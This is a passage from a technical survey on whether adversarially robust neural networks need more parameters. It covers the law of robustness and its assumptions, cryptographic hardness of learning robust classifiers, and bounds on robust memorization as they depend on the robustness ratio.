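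Those who think size matters can also explain these facts. On Li and Li's account, a network with enough parameters for its training set but too few for the full task would behave just as these networks do. Rice and colleagues also found that wider networks have lower robust test error, both at the best point of training and at the end, although training past the best point raised that error at every width they tried.

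Robust overfitting alone does not show which of the two readings is correct, because it also occurs in Li and Li's patch model, where a very small robust classifier exists.

### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

Even when a moderate-sized robust classifier exists and there is enough data to learn it, there may be no practical algorithm that can find it. Degwekar and colleagues built an example by modifying their earlier task, in which a leading bit reveals the label and an error-correcting code protects the rest of the input. They replaced the hard function g with a pseudorandom function F_k, which has a secret n-bit key k. Anyone with the key can compute F_k(x) quickly, but without it no efficient algorithm can distinguish the function's values from coin tosses. A classifier with the key built in is therefore both efficient and robust. But a learner gets only examples, not the key.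 Once the adversary has set the leading bit to 0, the learner has to predict F_k(x) to classify a new input, and no efficient algorithm can do that noticeably better than guessing.

There are 2^n keys, so a number of examples proportional to n is enough to identify a suitable classifier. The obvious method is to try every key, but for n = 128 there are about 3 × 10^38 keys, which is too many to try.

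The earlier task of Bubeck, Lee and colleagues relied on a pseudorandom generator with a secret that helps recognize its outputs. The task's efficient robust classifier had to try every combination of flipped bits. Three flips among 1,000 bits already give 166 million combinations, so the classifier could handle only a fixed number of flips, a limit that the error-correcting code removes.

The "win-win" theorem of Degwekar and colleagues shows that every task of this kind yields a one-way function. In the proof, an adversary perturbs examples from both classes. The perturbed classes hardly overlap, since a robust classifier can separate them. But no efficient algorithm can tell them apart, since otherwise a learner could use it as a robust classifier. A known theorem turns any such pair of distributions into a one-way function if an efficient process can sample from both. So either an efficient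 algorithm can learn robust classifiers or the task provides a new building block for cryptography. Degwekar and colleagues' optimistic reading is that efficient algorithms can learn robust classifiers for natural tasks.

The definition of "infeasible to learn" limits this reading, because it requires a single efficient adversary whose perturbations reduce every efficiently learned classifier to guessing. Image recognition does not meet that condition, since adversarially trained networks do far better than guessing. Their remaining errors could still be computationally hard to remove, but that hardness might not yield any cryptography.

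The theorem also does not apply to tasks that have no efficient robust classifier. In the original task with g, there is no short key that a classifier could contain. The proof fails for that task because it requires sampling labelled examples, which no efficient process can produce. If one could, the same argument would again yield a one-way function. It therefore matters whether the processes that produce photographs count as efficient.

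The optimistic reading is also compatible with a large but polynomial increase in size. Even in the task with a secret key, a robust classifier must decode the input and compute F_k, whereas an accurate one reads a single bit.

### Training that leads to fragile networks

Gradient descent may also pass over robust networks that are within its reach. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied two-layer ReLU networks trained in the ordinary way, without an adversary. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, further training keeps enlarging its parameters, and their direction approaches a solution of the problem

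minimize the sum of squared parameters, subject to yᵢ·f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example

The solution may be only a stationary point, which meets the first-order conditions for a minimum. Vardi and colleagues show that the tendency towards small weights can work against robustness in a network with a hidden layer. One might expect it to favour robustness, because in a linear classifier small weights mean a large distance between the examples and the boundary.

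In their example, there are d training inputs. Input xᵢ lies on the i-th coordinate axis at distance √d from the origin, and half of the inputs have label +1. Two networks with d neurons each fit all the labels:

f(x) = the sum over j of yⱼ·ReLU(2xⱼ·x/d − 1)
g(x) = the sum over j of yⱼ·ReLU(xⱼ·x/d)

Let d = 10,000. At each training input, only one neuron of f is active, and the input must move at least 50 before any other neuron switches on. In g, all the other neurons are exactly at their thresholds, so an adversary can flip the answer with a change of length 2.8 that slightly activates all 5,000 neurons of the opposite class. The fragile network g has smaller weights and no constant terms, so it does better on the minimization problem. Both networks have the same number of neurons, so size does not explain the difference in robustness.

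The general theorem covers m nearly perpendicular training inputs, with a fair share of each label. Whatever the network's width, a change of order √(d/m) flips the answer on every training input, and the same direction of change works for all of them. For random inputs, the theorem applies only when m is at most about √d. In experiments with up to d^1.5 random inputs and d up to 1,000, a single small perturbation still flipped at least 92% of the training examples. The size of the perturbation needed barely changed as the width varied from 100 to 8,000 neurons.

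These results show that making a network wider does not by itself make it robust, but not that a robust network can be small. The robust networks that Vardi and colleagues construct have one neuron per training example, whereas two neurons are enough to fit the labels. The law of robustness also requires one neuron per example to fit random labels smoothly.

Two later papers found the same tendency in data that forms clusters. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves that training produces networks that classify new inputs accurately but are not robust, although robust networks exist. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) identifies a mechanism in which each neuron learns an average of several cluster centres instead of a single centre. An adversary can exploit this by pushing an input against the averaged direction. The paper also reports that more detailed supervision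 can make networks more robust.

All three analyses concern ordinary training, so they help explain why ordinary networks are fragile, but not why adversarially trained networks fail on new images. Adversarial training changes the loss, and in Li and Li's patch model this change is enough to make a network switch from weak features to strong ones.

### Classifiers with fewer classes

In *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020), Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues call a classifier simple if it has few output classes, regardless of how many parameters it has. The title therefore does not contradict the idea that robust classifiers must be complex. The researchers chose a target class in CIFAR-10 and adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks to distinguish it from the rest. One network had only the labels "target" and "other", while the others had progressively finer labels, up to all ten classes.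 An attack counted as successful only if it switched the network's prediction into or out of the target class, so every network faced the same test.

Averaged over 20 random orderings of the classes, robust accuracy was highest with two labels and fell as the number of labels grew, mostly between two and six. After ordinary training, standard accuracy rose slightly with finer labels. The robustness result seems to conflict with the benefit of detailed supervision in *Feature Averaging*, though the networks there were not adversarially trained.

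Qian and colleagues then trained one two-class network for each of the ten classes and assigned each input to the class whose network scored highest. This combination was somewhat more robust to a 20-step gradient attack than a single ten-class network of the same design.

| Network on CIFAR-10 | Attack | Robust accuracy, single network | Robust accuracy, ten two-class networks |
|---|---|---|---|
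| Small convolutional network | ℓ2, radius 0.5 | 47.4% | 55.4% |
| ResNet-18 | ℓ2, radius 0.5 | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| ResNet-18 | ℓ∞, radius 8/255 | 43.2% | 44.4% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, radius 8/255 | 43.9% | 44.7% |

Part of the gain may come from a weakness in the attack. Qian and colleagues found that the gradients of the ten networks point in different directions, which makes it harder for a gradient-based attack to find a successful perturbation. The combination also has about ten times as many parameters as the single network, so the comparison does not show that smaller models are more robust.

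## Which assumptions the law of robustness needs

The law of robustness depends less on a specially built task than the other arguments that robustness requires size. But the proof that smoothly fitting n points in d dimensions takes about nd parameters assumes bounded parameters, inputs with isoperimetry, and squared error on a single output. Researchers have since tried to remove each assumption. Some turned out to be unnecessary, but without isoperimetry the factor of d can vanish.

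### Bounded parameters

A single real number can hold unlimited information, so the number of parameters is a poor measure of a model's complexity unless their size is limited. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, show this with a three-layer network that has one real parameter. In effect, the parameter selects a function from a fixed list of smooth functions, which is long enough to include a good fit for almost any set of labels. The network's Lipschitz constant stays far below the minimum the law would give for a one-parameter model.

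The counting step of the proof explains why the law fails here. The bound depends on about p·log(WJ/Δ), where W is the diameter of the parameter region, J the output's sensitivity to the parameters and Δ the margin below the noise level. For weights of ordinary size, the logarithm is modest. But fitting 10,000 coin-toss labels smoothly in 100 dimensions takes a list of roughly exp(1,000,000) functions. A single parameter that can select any function on the list needs a range of that size, whose logarithm is about a million. One parameter can then do what would otherwise take a million, so the law limits the information that the parameters carry rather than their number. The counterexample uses a purpose-built activation function, so it remains open whether three-layer ReLU networks can break the law in the same way.

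The law also limits what can be gained by making a large network small after training. In distillation, a small network learns to imitate a large one. Bubeck and Sellke prove that this improves the trade-off for the small network by at most a factor logarithmic in the size of the large one. Pruning deletes most of the weights, and the choice of which to keep can itself store information about the labels. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) extended the law to such sparse networks by using an effective parameter count. According to Peter, this count includes the mutual information between the pattern of deletions and the training data, which measures how much the pattern reveals about the data.

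### Two layers with arbitrary weights

For two-layer networks, the law of robustness does not require bounded weights. Shmalo proves this for piecewise linear activations by showing that enormous weights give a smooth network of this kind no real advantage.

The output of a two-layer ReLU network bends only along certain hyperplanes, one for each neuron, where that neuron switches on. Two neurons with the same hyperplane can cancel. For example, 1,000,000·ReLU(t) − 1,000,000·ReLU(t) is zero, however large the weights. Shmalo therefore merges all neurons that share a hyperplane and rewrites the network as a linear function plus terms of the form

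α·ReLU(u·x − t), with u of length 1 and a different hyperplane for each term

The key lemma is that if the network has Lipschitz constant L, every coefficient satisfies |α| ≤ 2L. Each hyperplane contains a point that lies on none of the others, because two different hyperplanes intersect, if at all, in a set of lower dimension. Near this point, all the other terms are linear, so the slope of the output changes by exactly α as the input crosses the hyperplane at a right angle. The slopes on both sides lie between −L and L, so |α| is at most 2L.

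The slope changes at kinks on different hyperplanes cannot cancel everywhere, even when the kinks are very close. For example, the function 1,000·ReLU(t) − 1,000·ReLU(t − 0.001) stays between 0 and 1, but it has a slope of 1,000 between its two kinks.

The lemma turns a limit on smoothness into a limit on the rewritten weights, whatever the original ones were. The proof can then cover all smooth networks with a finite set of functions, as it does for bounded parameters. For inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere in at least three dimensions, or from a Gaussian distribution, the result for m neurons is

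Lipschitz constant ≥ c·Δ·√( n / (m·log(C·m·n·d/Δ)) )

for constants c and C. Shmalo also proves a version that counts only distinct hyperplanes, so duplicate neurons do not make a smoother fit possible. On a circle the lemma fails, because each line crosses the circle in just two points and other kinks can sit exactly on both.

The lemma does not extend to smooth activations, even in high dimensions, because a network that uses them can have a small Lipschitz constant and arbitrarily large weights. For example, the function 1,000·tanh(t + 0.001) − 1,000·tanh(t) is almost the derivative of tanh, and its slope never exceeds about 0.77. If the shift of 0.001 shrinks and the weights of 1,000 grow in proportion, the weights increase without limit while the function hardly changes.

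For arbitrary Lipschitz activations and weights, Shmalo proves the conjecture only for networks with a few neurons, and only when n is large enough relative to d. The output of a network with m neurons depends on at most m projections of the input. Among many examples, some with opposite labels have nearly the same projections, so the output has to change over a short distance. The conjecture remains open for wider networks with smooth activations, and it is also unknown whether the logarithm is needed.

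### Inputs without isoperimetry

Isoperimetry is the source of the factor d. Wu and colleagues do without it and assume only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, in any norm. For a region of diameter D they show

P[ |f(x) − E f| ≥ t ] ≤ 2·exp(−t² / (2D²L²))

The dimension no longer appears in the exponent, and the rest of the proof gives a Lipschitz constant of at least order Δ·√(n/p). A smooth fit then needs at least about n parameters, which is no more than a rough fit needs.

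A weaker lower bound could just reflect a weaker proof, but for some inputs the factor d really is unnecessary. Suppose that each input has a single coordinate equal to 1 and zeros elsewhere, with the position of the 1 chosen at random among d = 10 billion. A sample of 10,000 such inputs almost certainly contains no repeats. Let k(i) be the position of the 1 in example i. The function

f(x) = the sum over i of yᵢ·max(0, 4·x_k(i) − 3)

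fits every label. Within the unit ball at most one term is active at a time, since two coordinates above 0.75 would make the input too long, so the Lipschitz constant is 4. The function takes two numbers per example, a position and a label, or 20,000 in all, whereas nd is 100 trillion.

Bubeck and Sellke allow mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, and one could call this a mixture of 10 billion single points. But the theorem needs many more examples than components. In Peter's version with explicit constants, a mixture of k components requires

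n·Δ² ≥ 4,096·k·log(16k/δ)

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For ten components, Δ = 1 and δ = 1%, this comes to about 400,000 examples, although Peter did not try to make the constants small. Peter also shows that when the components differ in how strongly they concentrate, their weighted average governs the bound. The original reduction used the worst component.

Some conditions are weaker than isoperimetry but still restrict the data. Under one of them, exponential concentration, the chance that an L-Lipschitz function strays from its mean by t falls off like exp(−t·√d/L) instead of exp(−t²·d/L²). Bubeck and Sellke remark that their method then gives a lower bound of n√d/p on the Lipschitz constant. The table shows how many parameters a model needs before each bound permits a Lipschitz constant of 1, for 10,000 points with coin-toss labels in 100 dimensions, ignoring constant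 factors and logarithms.

| Condition on the inputs | Lower bound on the Lipschitz constant | Parameters at which it falls to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Isoperimetry | √(nd/p) | 1,000,000 |
| Exponential concentration | n√d/p | 100,000 |
| Inputs in a ball of radius 1 | √(n/p) | 10,000 |

Peter recovered the original rate √(nd/p) under exponential concentration, but only while p times a logarithmic factor is at most 61n. When that factor is 17.7, this allows about 3.4 parameters per example. Peter also proved that some such limit is unavoidable. The improvement therefore applies to models too small to be smooth in high dimensions. Up to a small factor that depends on log d, it covers all suitably scaled log-concave distributions, including the uniform distribution on any convex body.

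Wu and colleagues have a second bound, of order Δ·n^(1/d), that holds for every function, however many parameters it has. In a d-dimensional ball, n points cannot all be further apart than about n^(−1/d), and when neighbouring inputs have different noise, a function that fits the noise must be steep between them. With 10,000 examples, the factor n^(1/d) is 2.5 in 10 dimensions and 1.1 in 100. In 10 dimensions it reaches 10 only with 10 billion examples. Adding parameters therefore cannot keep the function smooth once n is exponentially large in d.

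Wu and colleagues conclude that big data hurts robust interpolation, and suggest using fewer examples or adding coordinates that spread the inputs out. But the bound applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level. With many neighbouring examples, a model can average their conflicting labels and be both smoother and more accurate, so the bound is a better reason to avoid fitting the noise than to use fewer examples.

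Nobody knows which row of the table describes photographs. Bubeck and Sellke point out that for inputs on a k-dimensional surface, the law holds with k in place of d if the surface has enough positive curvature everywhere, as a sphere does. They hope the law also holds for real data, with the data's effective dimension in place of d. The scale of the surface also matters, because a sphere of radius r behaves as if its dimension were k/r². A tight cluster of images could therefore count as higher-dimensional than it is.

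Independence of the examples matters much less. Peter proves the law at the same rate for inputs that form a stationary Markov chain, in which each input depends on the one before, like successive frames of a video. The label noise must still be independent given the inputs. Dependence between the inputs raises the number of examples the theorem requires but does not change the trade-off between p and smoothness.

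### Other losses and several outputs

Networks that classify images usually have one output per class and train on cross-entropy, a loss that penalizes low predicted probability for the correct label. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2025), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence losses*, extended the law to a family that includes the common classification losses. Each loss in the family comes from a convex function φ:

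D(y, f) = φ(y) − φ(f) − φ′(f)·(y − f)

This is the height of φ at y above its tangent line at f. For φ(t) = t², it equals the squared error, (y − f)². For all these losses, the best prediction for an input is the average of its possible labels. So a model that beats this average on the training set must be fitting the noise, as with squared error.

For K outputs, Das and colleagues' bound on the Lipschitz constant shrinks by a factor of K, and the number of examples it requires grows as K³. Peter's bound, for squared error, shrinks by only √K, and the number of examples it requires does not depend on K. For 1,000 classes, Peter's bound therefore shrinks by a factor of about 32 instead of 1,000. If the noise is independent of the input, Peter's bound does not shrink.

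### Distance to the decision boundary

Multiplying a classifier's score by a positive factor changes its Lipschitz constant but not its adversarial examples. Squared error prevents this rescaling by penalizing outputs that differ from the ±1 labels, whereas classification error depends only on the score's sign. Cross-entropy training keeps enlarging the scores after the network has classified every training example correctly, which can raise the Lipschitz constant even if the decision boundary does not move.

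Jonas von Berg and co-authors, in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore measure the boundary directly. They define the class stability of a classifier f as

S(f) = E[ distance from x to the nearest input that f labels differently ]

Suppose f classifies each point x on a line by its sign, and the inputs −3 and 1 are equally likely. Then S(f) is 2, whether the score is x or x/100.

Their theorem concerns a finite class of classifiers and isoperimetric inputs with constant c. Let p be the logarithm of the number of classifiers, which plays the part of the number of parameters, and suppose p ≥ n. Let R be the lowest error rate on fresh inputs that any classifier in the class achieves. Then, with high probability, every classifier whose error rate on the training set is at most R − Δ satisfies

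S(f) < max{ (C/Δ)·√(cp/(nd)), √((8c/d)·log(2C/Δ)) }

for some constant C, given enough examples and mild regularity conditions. In high dimensions the first term is the important one. If p is about n, the average distance to the boundary is at most of order 1/√d, and raising it to order 1 takes p of order nd. This is the same exchange rate between size and smoothness as in the original law. The condition R ≥ Δ replaces the noise level, so the theorem again gives nothing for a task that some classifier in the class solves perfectly.

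Under isoperimetry, a classifier f in this theorem can be stable mainly because it almost always gives the same output. The signed distance to the boundary, positive where f outputs +1 and negative where it outputs −1, has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so nearly all its values lie within about 1/√d of their mean. If the average distance is much larger than that, nearly all fresh inputs must be on the same side. With d = 100, c = 1 and S(f) = 1, fewer than one input in 100 billion receives the rarer output. Such a classifier can still fit its training set by making a small exception around each example with the rarer label.

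Mixtures avoid this problem because each class can have its own distribution, and von Berg and colleagues note that their framework extends to mixtures. For infinite function classes, such as networks with real weights, they use the average of |g(x)| divided by the Lipschitz constant of the score g. Rescaling the score does not change this ratio, and the ratio is never larger than the average distance to the boundary. It obeys a similar bound, up to logarithmic factors.

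They also trained networks of different widths to see whether stability grows with size. The fully connected networks had four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 neurons, and the convolutional ones had widths of 128 to 1,024. They trained each network without adversarial training until it classified at least 99% of the training images correctly. They left out an eight-layer network of width 128 because it did not reach that accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 400 passes through the data. For each test image, they ran several ℓ2 attacks and recorded the smallest change that altered the network's prediction.

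On CIFAR-10, stability rose with width for both kinds of network and levelled off for the widest fully connected ones. On MNIST, the eight-layer networks at first became less stable as they got wider. The narrow ones had needed up to seven training passes to reach 99% accuracy, while the widest had needed only two, and longer training moves the decision boundary further from the images. When every network trained for seven passes, stability rose with width throughout. The length of training can therefore produce or hide an effect of size, so comparisons between networks have to control for it.

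Several features of the experiments limit what they can show about robustness:

- The fully connected networks had a test accuracy of only about 50% on CIFAR-10. The measure counts the distance to a change of answer even when the answer is wrong, so a network can gain stability by being firmly mistaken.
- An attack may miss the nearest point across the boundary, which makes the measured distance too long. If no attack succeeded within a distance of 2, the researchers recorded 2, which makes it too short. This happened mostly with the largest networks. The averages are therefore neither upper nor lower bounds.
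- The main experiments vary width but not n or d, so they do not test whether the required size is proportional to nd. Counting weights, the eight-layer networks on CIFAR-10 have between about 1.2 and 36 million parameters, all below the 154 million that nd gives for raw pixels.

Von Berg and colleagues also tested networks on Gaussian inputs in 784 dimensions, labelled with a linear rule. When the inputs had low variance, stability rose with width and then levelled off, as on real images. When they had high variance, and hence weaker concentration, stability fell for the widest networks. The researchers think this suggests that the benefit of size depends on isoperimetry, though confirming it would take more widths and datasets.

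### Whether enough parameters guarantee smoothness

The law gives a necessary condition for robustness. *Beyond the universal law of robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) shows that whether this condition is also sufficient depends on the model. Random features models, in which training adjusts only the output layer, stay non-robust at every size. A neural tangent kernel model replaces the network with a linear approximation around its starting weights, and training can in effect adjust the first layer too. This model is robust once p reaches about nd if its activation is even, meaning that it gives the same output for t and −t.

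Two models can therefore have the same number of parameters and the same training data, yet only one becomes smooth. The positive result is narrow, since ReLU is not an even function and real networks move away from the linear approximation during training. Robustness here also means low values of a particular sensitivity measure, not a small Lipschitz constant.

Adversarial training does not remove the problem for random features. In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) derived an exact formula for the robust error of adversarially trained random features models, in the limit where the number of examples n, the dimension d and the number of features grow in proportion. In this setting, a large number of features can raise the robust test error, so robust error need not fall steadily as a model grows towards nd parameters. This does not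 contradict the law, because the number of trained parameters stays proportional to n, far below nd.

Even where a smooth fit exists, training may not find it. Shmalo trained two-layer ReLU networks on 192 randomly labelled points in 24 dimensions, with a penalty on large weights to encourage smooth solutions.

| Neurons | √(n/m) | Steepest slope found |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 96 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
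| 384 | 0.7 | 4.8 |

Using sixteen times as many neurons made the fit only slightly smoother. The penalty is an imperfect proxy for the Lipschitz constant, so a better method might get a smoother fit from the extra neurons. The smaller networks may also be unable to fit the data with a Lipschitz constant as low as √(n/m).

### From a smooth fit to robust test error

In *Does Order Matter*, Himadri Mandal and co-authors also prove that an adversary hardly changes how smooth a fit to noise can be. For a function f, let f⁺(x) be its highest value within the perturbation radius of x, and f⁻(x) its lowest. The worst squared error that the adversary can cause is

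max{ (f⁺(x) − y)², (f⁻(x) − y)² }

If f has Lipschitz constant L, then f⁺ and f⁻ have Lipschitz constants of at most L. The robust loss is therefore a combination of two ordinary losses from functions at least as smooth as f. So the Rademacher complexity of the robust losses, which measures how well they can fit random signs, is at most twice that of the ordinary losses.

From this, Mandal and colleagues recover the n^(1/d) bound of Wu and colleagues for robust losses. The gap the argument relies on is guaranteed only when L times the perturbation radius is small. For an exact fit to coin-toss labels and a radius of 0.1, L must be below 10. More importantly, the argument covers all functions with Lipschitz constant L at once, regardless of their number of parameters. The theorem therefore connects smoothness with robust generalization but does not show how either depends on model size.

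For that they turn to measurements on MNIST. They trained 100 convolutional networks, combining ten training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 images with ten widths, which gave between about 25,000 and 2.4 million parameters. Training was again without an adversary and ended once the test loss had stopped improving for ten passes. They squeezed each output into the range from −1 to 1 and recorded the steepest slope between any two training images. The best fit was

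slope ∝ n^0.16 · p^0.03

although this formula explained only 31% of the variation. For an effective dimension of 10, the bound of Wu and colleagues grows as n^0.1, whereas the law of robustness has n^0.5 · p^(−0.5). Mandal and colleagues conclude that MNIST is closer to the former.

The measurement can hardly distinguish between the two. Because the outputs lie between −1 and 1, the slope between two images is at most 2 divided by the distance between them. A network of any size that classifies its training images confidently comes close to this limit for the nearest pair with different labels. The recorded slope then mainly reflects how close together the images are, and that distance shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d) as the number of training images, n, grows. Slopes between pairs of training images also don't capture the steep directions that an adversary would use, which lead away from those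 images.

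## How many parameters it takes to fit a finite training set robustly

The law of robustness concerns functions that are smooth everywhere. A weaker requirement, called robust memorization, is that a network give the right label throughout a ball around each training example. Such a network has zero robust training error, but it may do anything outside the balls. The number of parameters needed depends on how large the balls are compared with the distance between examples of different classes.

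### The robustness ratio

Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, express this comparison as a robustness ratio:

ρ = perturbation radius / (half the separation)

At ρ = 0, the task is ordinary memorization. At ρ = 1, the balls around the two closest examples with different labels touch, so no continuous function can fit both.

The number of parameters needed depends on the radius and the separation only through their ratio, because the data can be rescaled without adding parameters. Suppose f robustly memorizes a dataset with separation 1 and radius 0.1. If every input is multiplied by 10, the function f(x/10) robustly memorizes the new dataset with separation 10 and radius 1. This function has the same number of parameters as f, since it is f with the first layer's weights divided by 10.

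In the ℓ∞ norm, the gaps that Yang and colleagues measured in image datasets give ratios of about 0.06 for Restricted ImageNet, 0.27 for MNIST, 0.29 for CIFAR-10 and 0.66 for SVHN.

### The cost without robustness

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) proved in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* that a ReLU network can memorize N separated points with only about √N parameters, plus d to read the d-dimensional input. Their network first projects the points onto a line, keeping them at least 2 apart, and divides them into about √N groups of √N neighbours. For each group, it stores the positions in one long whole number and the labels in another. The remaining layers read these numbers a few bits at a time until they find the position that matches the input, then output the corresponding label. With a million points, there are roughly 1,000 groups, and each weight that stores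 labels holds about 1,000 of them.

Up to logarithmic factors, no ReLU network can do better. A class of networks that can memorize any N points must have a VC dimension of at least N, and W parameters give a VC dimension of at most order W², so W must be at least of order √N.

The construction is only 12 neurons wide but about √N layers deep. With L layers, where L is at most √N, about N/L parameters are enough. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) states the trade-off in terms of width and depth, whose product has to be about √N for reasonably separated points, again up to logarithmic factors.

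### Balls that nearly touch

Robustness raises the required VC dimension from about N to about Nd when ρ is close to 1. Gao, Cai and colleagues proved this in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019), using N/2 tiny clusters of points placed far apart. Each cluster has d points, one a short step along each axis from the centre. However these points are labelled, a plane separates the +1 points from the −1 points. Since the cluster is tiny compared with the balls, one ball can cover the +1 points and another, on the other side of the plane, can cover the −1 points. A class of networks that can robustly memorize any N points can therefore produce every labelling of all Nd/2 cluster points.

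Li and colleagues proved that the number of parameters needed is at least of order √(Nd) and at most about Nd, apart from logarithmic factors. Their upper bound covers ratios below 1/2. Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks*, extended it to every ratio below 1 and removed the logarithms. For each example, their network computes a function that equals the example's label, a positive whole number, throughout the example's ball and falls to zero before it reaches any ball with a different label. The network passes the input from layer to layer, along with the largest function value found so far. This takes (N − 1)(12d + 5) + 2 nonzero parameters.

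Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a network needs 10³ parameters to memorize N = 10⁶ points in d = 100 dimensions, and between 10⁴ and 10⁸ to memorize them robustly when the balls around them nearly touch.

The VC dimension must be at least of order Nd. A deep network with W parameters can have a VC dimension of order W², so this requirement gives a lower bound of only √(Nd) parameters. If the number of layers is fixed, the VC dimension is at most proportional to W·log W, so a shallow network needs about Nd parameters, up to a logarithmic factor.

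Limited precision has a similar effect. Vardi and colleagues point out that a network of W weights with B bits each can be written down in at most about W·(B + 2·log₂W) bits, so its VC dimension cannot exceed that number. In the example, a network with 32-bit weights needs at least about 17,000 parameters for ordinary memorization and 700,000 for robust memorization with nearly touching balls. The square-root bounds are therefore far too low for practical networks, and robustness at this extreme ratio can multiply the required size by a factor not far below d.

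### How the cost depends on the ratio

Kim and colleagues extended both kinds of bound to all ratios, in the ℓ2 norm. Up to a constant, any network size that suffices for every dataset must be at least

(ρ²·min{N, d} + 1)·d + min{1/√(1 − ρ²), √d}·√N

The second term refines the argument of Gao and colleagues. It is a lower bound on the VC dimension of order N/(1 − ρ²), capped at Nd. This is only 1.3N at ρ = 0.5 and 5.3N at ρ = 0.9. With d = 100, it reaches Nd at about ρ = 0.995. The factor d therefore appears only when the balls almost touch, and the ratios measured in image datasets are much lower.

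Their upper bounds fall into three ranges, apart from logarithms and the d parameters that read the input:

| Range of ρ | Sufficient number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Up to 1/(5N√d) | √N |
| From there to 1/(5√d) | N·d^(1/4)·ρ^(1/2), with a small error |
| Above 1/(5√d) | N·d²·ρ⁴ |

In the lowest range, robust memorization needs no more parameters than ordinary memorization. In the highest range, the bound is Nd² rather than Nd because Kim and colleagues count every entry of the weight matrices, including zeros. The network of Yu, Gao and Zhang has about 2N layers of 3d neurons, and most of its roughly 9d² weights per layer are zero.

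The error in the middle range is the probability that a random point in a ball gets the wrong label. The construction can make this error as small as desired, but an example still counts fully towards the robust training error if any part of its ball has the wrong label. Kim and colleagues can remove the error by adding discontinuous threshold units. With ReLU units alone, the best guarantee for entire balls in this range takes about N parameters and comes from the construction in Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*.

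For N = 10⁶ and d = 100, the bounds for entire balls are as follows, again ignoring constants and logarithms and counting zeros.

| ρ | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1,100 | 1 million |
| 0.1 | 1,200 | 1 million |
| 0.5 | 3,800 | 600 million |
| 0.99 | 17,000 | 10 billion |

At ρ = 10⁻⁴, accepting the small error lowers the upper bound to about 32,000. If we count only nonzero weights, 100 million are enough in every row.

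In this example, robustness is known to require no extra parameters up to a ratio of 2 × 10⁻⁸, and the lower bound rises well above the number needed for ordinary memorization only when ρ passes about 0.3. Between these values, nobody knows whether robustness requires more parameters. Kim and colleagues conclude that robustness demands significantly more parameters as ρ grows. Their upper bounds grow steeply, but the proven increase in this example is about fifteenfold. The conference version of *The Cost of Robustness* adds that the bounds match for every ratio, up to logarithmic factors, when d is at least comparable to N. This result does not cover CIFAR-10, which has far more training images than coordinates.

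The range where robustness is known to need no extra parameters is also too small to matter for images. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, it ends at a ratio of about 7 × 10⁻⁸. The ℓ∞ gap in CIFAR-10 is 0.212, so its ℓ2 separation is at most 0.212·√3,072, or about 12, and the range covers only ℓ2 changes of less than a millionth. By comparison, one step of brightness in a single colour value is 1/255, or about 0.004. The ℓ2 radius of 36/255 that Prach and Lampert used gives a ratio of at least 0.024, which is in the highest of the three ranges.

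### Why small balls cost nothing

The construction for small ratios turns robust memorization into ordinary memorization in a few steps. It first projects the data from d dimensions to m, which is of order log N. A suitable projection shrinks the distances between examples by at most a factor of about √(d/m). The balls keep their radius, because a perturbation may lie entirely within the m remaining directions, so the ratio can grow by the same factor. Going from 10,000 dimensions to 100, for example, keeps the balls apart only if ρ is at most about 0.04.

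The network then scales up the projected data until examples with different labels are at least √m apart, and divides the space into unit cubes. Each cube has a diagonal of √m, so no cube contains examples with different labels.

A ball could still cross the wall between two cubes, so the network shifts the data to keep every example away from the walls. In each coordinate, a fraction 2/(3N) of all shifts would bring a given example within 1/(3N) of a wall. Together, the N examples rule out at most two thirds of the shifts, so a suitable one always exists. Each enlarged ball then lies inside a single cube if its radius is at most 1/(4N). The N in the limit 1/(5N√d) comes from this requirement, and the √d comes from the projection.

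Finally, the network rounds each coordinate down to a whole number and combines the results into a single index for the cube. Every point in a ball now has the same index, so the network of Vardi and colleagues can look up the label using about √N parameters.

For larger balls, no single shift protects all examples, so Kim and colleagues divide the data into groups of about 1/(ρ√d) examples and shift the grid separately for each group. With N = 10⁶, d = 100 and ρ = 10⁻⁴, there are 1,000 groups of 1,000 examples. Each group takes about √1,000, or 32, parameters, which gives the total of 32,000. While the network handles one group, balls from other groups may cross the walls. Because a ReLU network is continuous, it cannot jump from one whole number to the next, so it gives wrong values in a thin band along each wall. These bands cause the small error in the middle range.

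### Width

The first term of Kim and colleagues' lower bound comes from the number of neurons in the first layer. Consider d examples of one class, each at distance 1 from the origin along a different axis, and one example of the other class at the origin. The separation is 1, so the balls have radius ρ/2. A first layer with m neurons computes m weighted sums of the input, so moving the input within some subspace of at least d − m dimensions does not change them. Any such subspace passes within √(m/d) of at least one of the d examples. If ρ exceeds this distance, the adversary can move that example and the origin to two points with the same first-layer output. The layer therefore needs at least ρ²d neurons.

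With d = 100, a single neuron can separate the two classes by summing the coordinates. The plane where this sum equals 1/2 is 0.05 from every example, so the neuron is robust up to ρ = 0.1. Above that value, the bound requires more than one neuron, and at ρ = 0.5 the layer needs 25.

For N > d, a width of about ρ²d is also sufficient, up to logarithmic factors. Egosi and colleagues had shown that a width of order log N is enough when ρ is at most of order 1/√d. They also proved that at any fixed width below d, the ratio achievable on every dataset shrinks as a power of N. The constants in that theorem are large, so it rules out networks of width 12, such as the memorizer of Vardi and colleagues, only for datasets of more than about 10²² examples.

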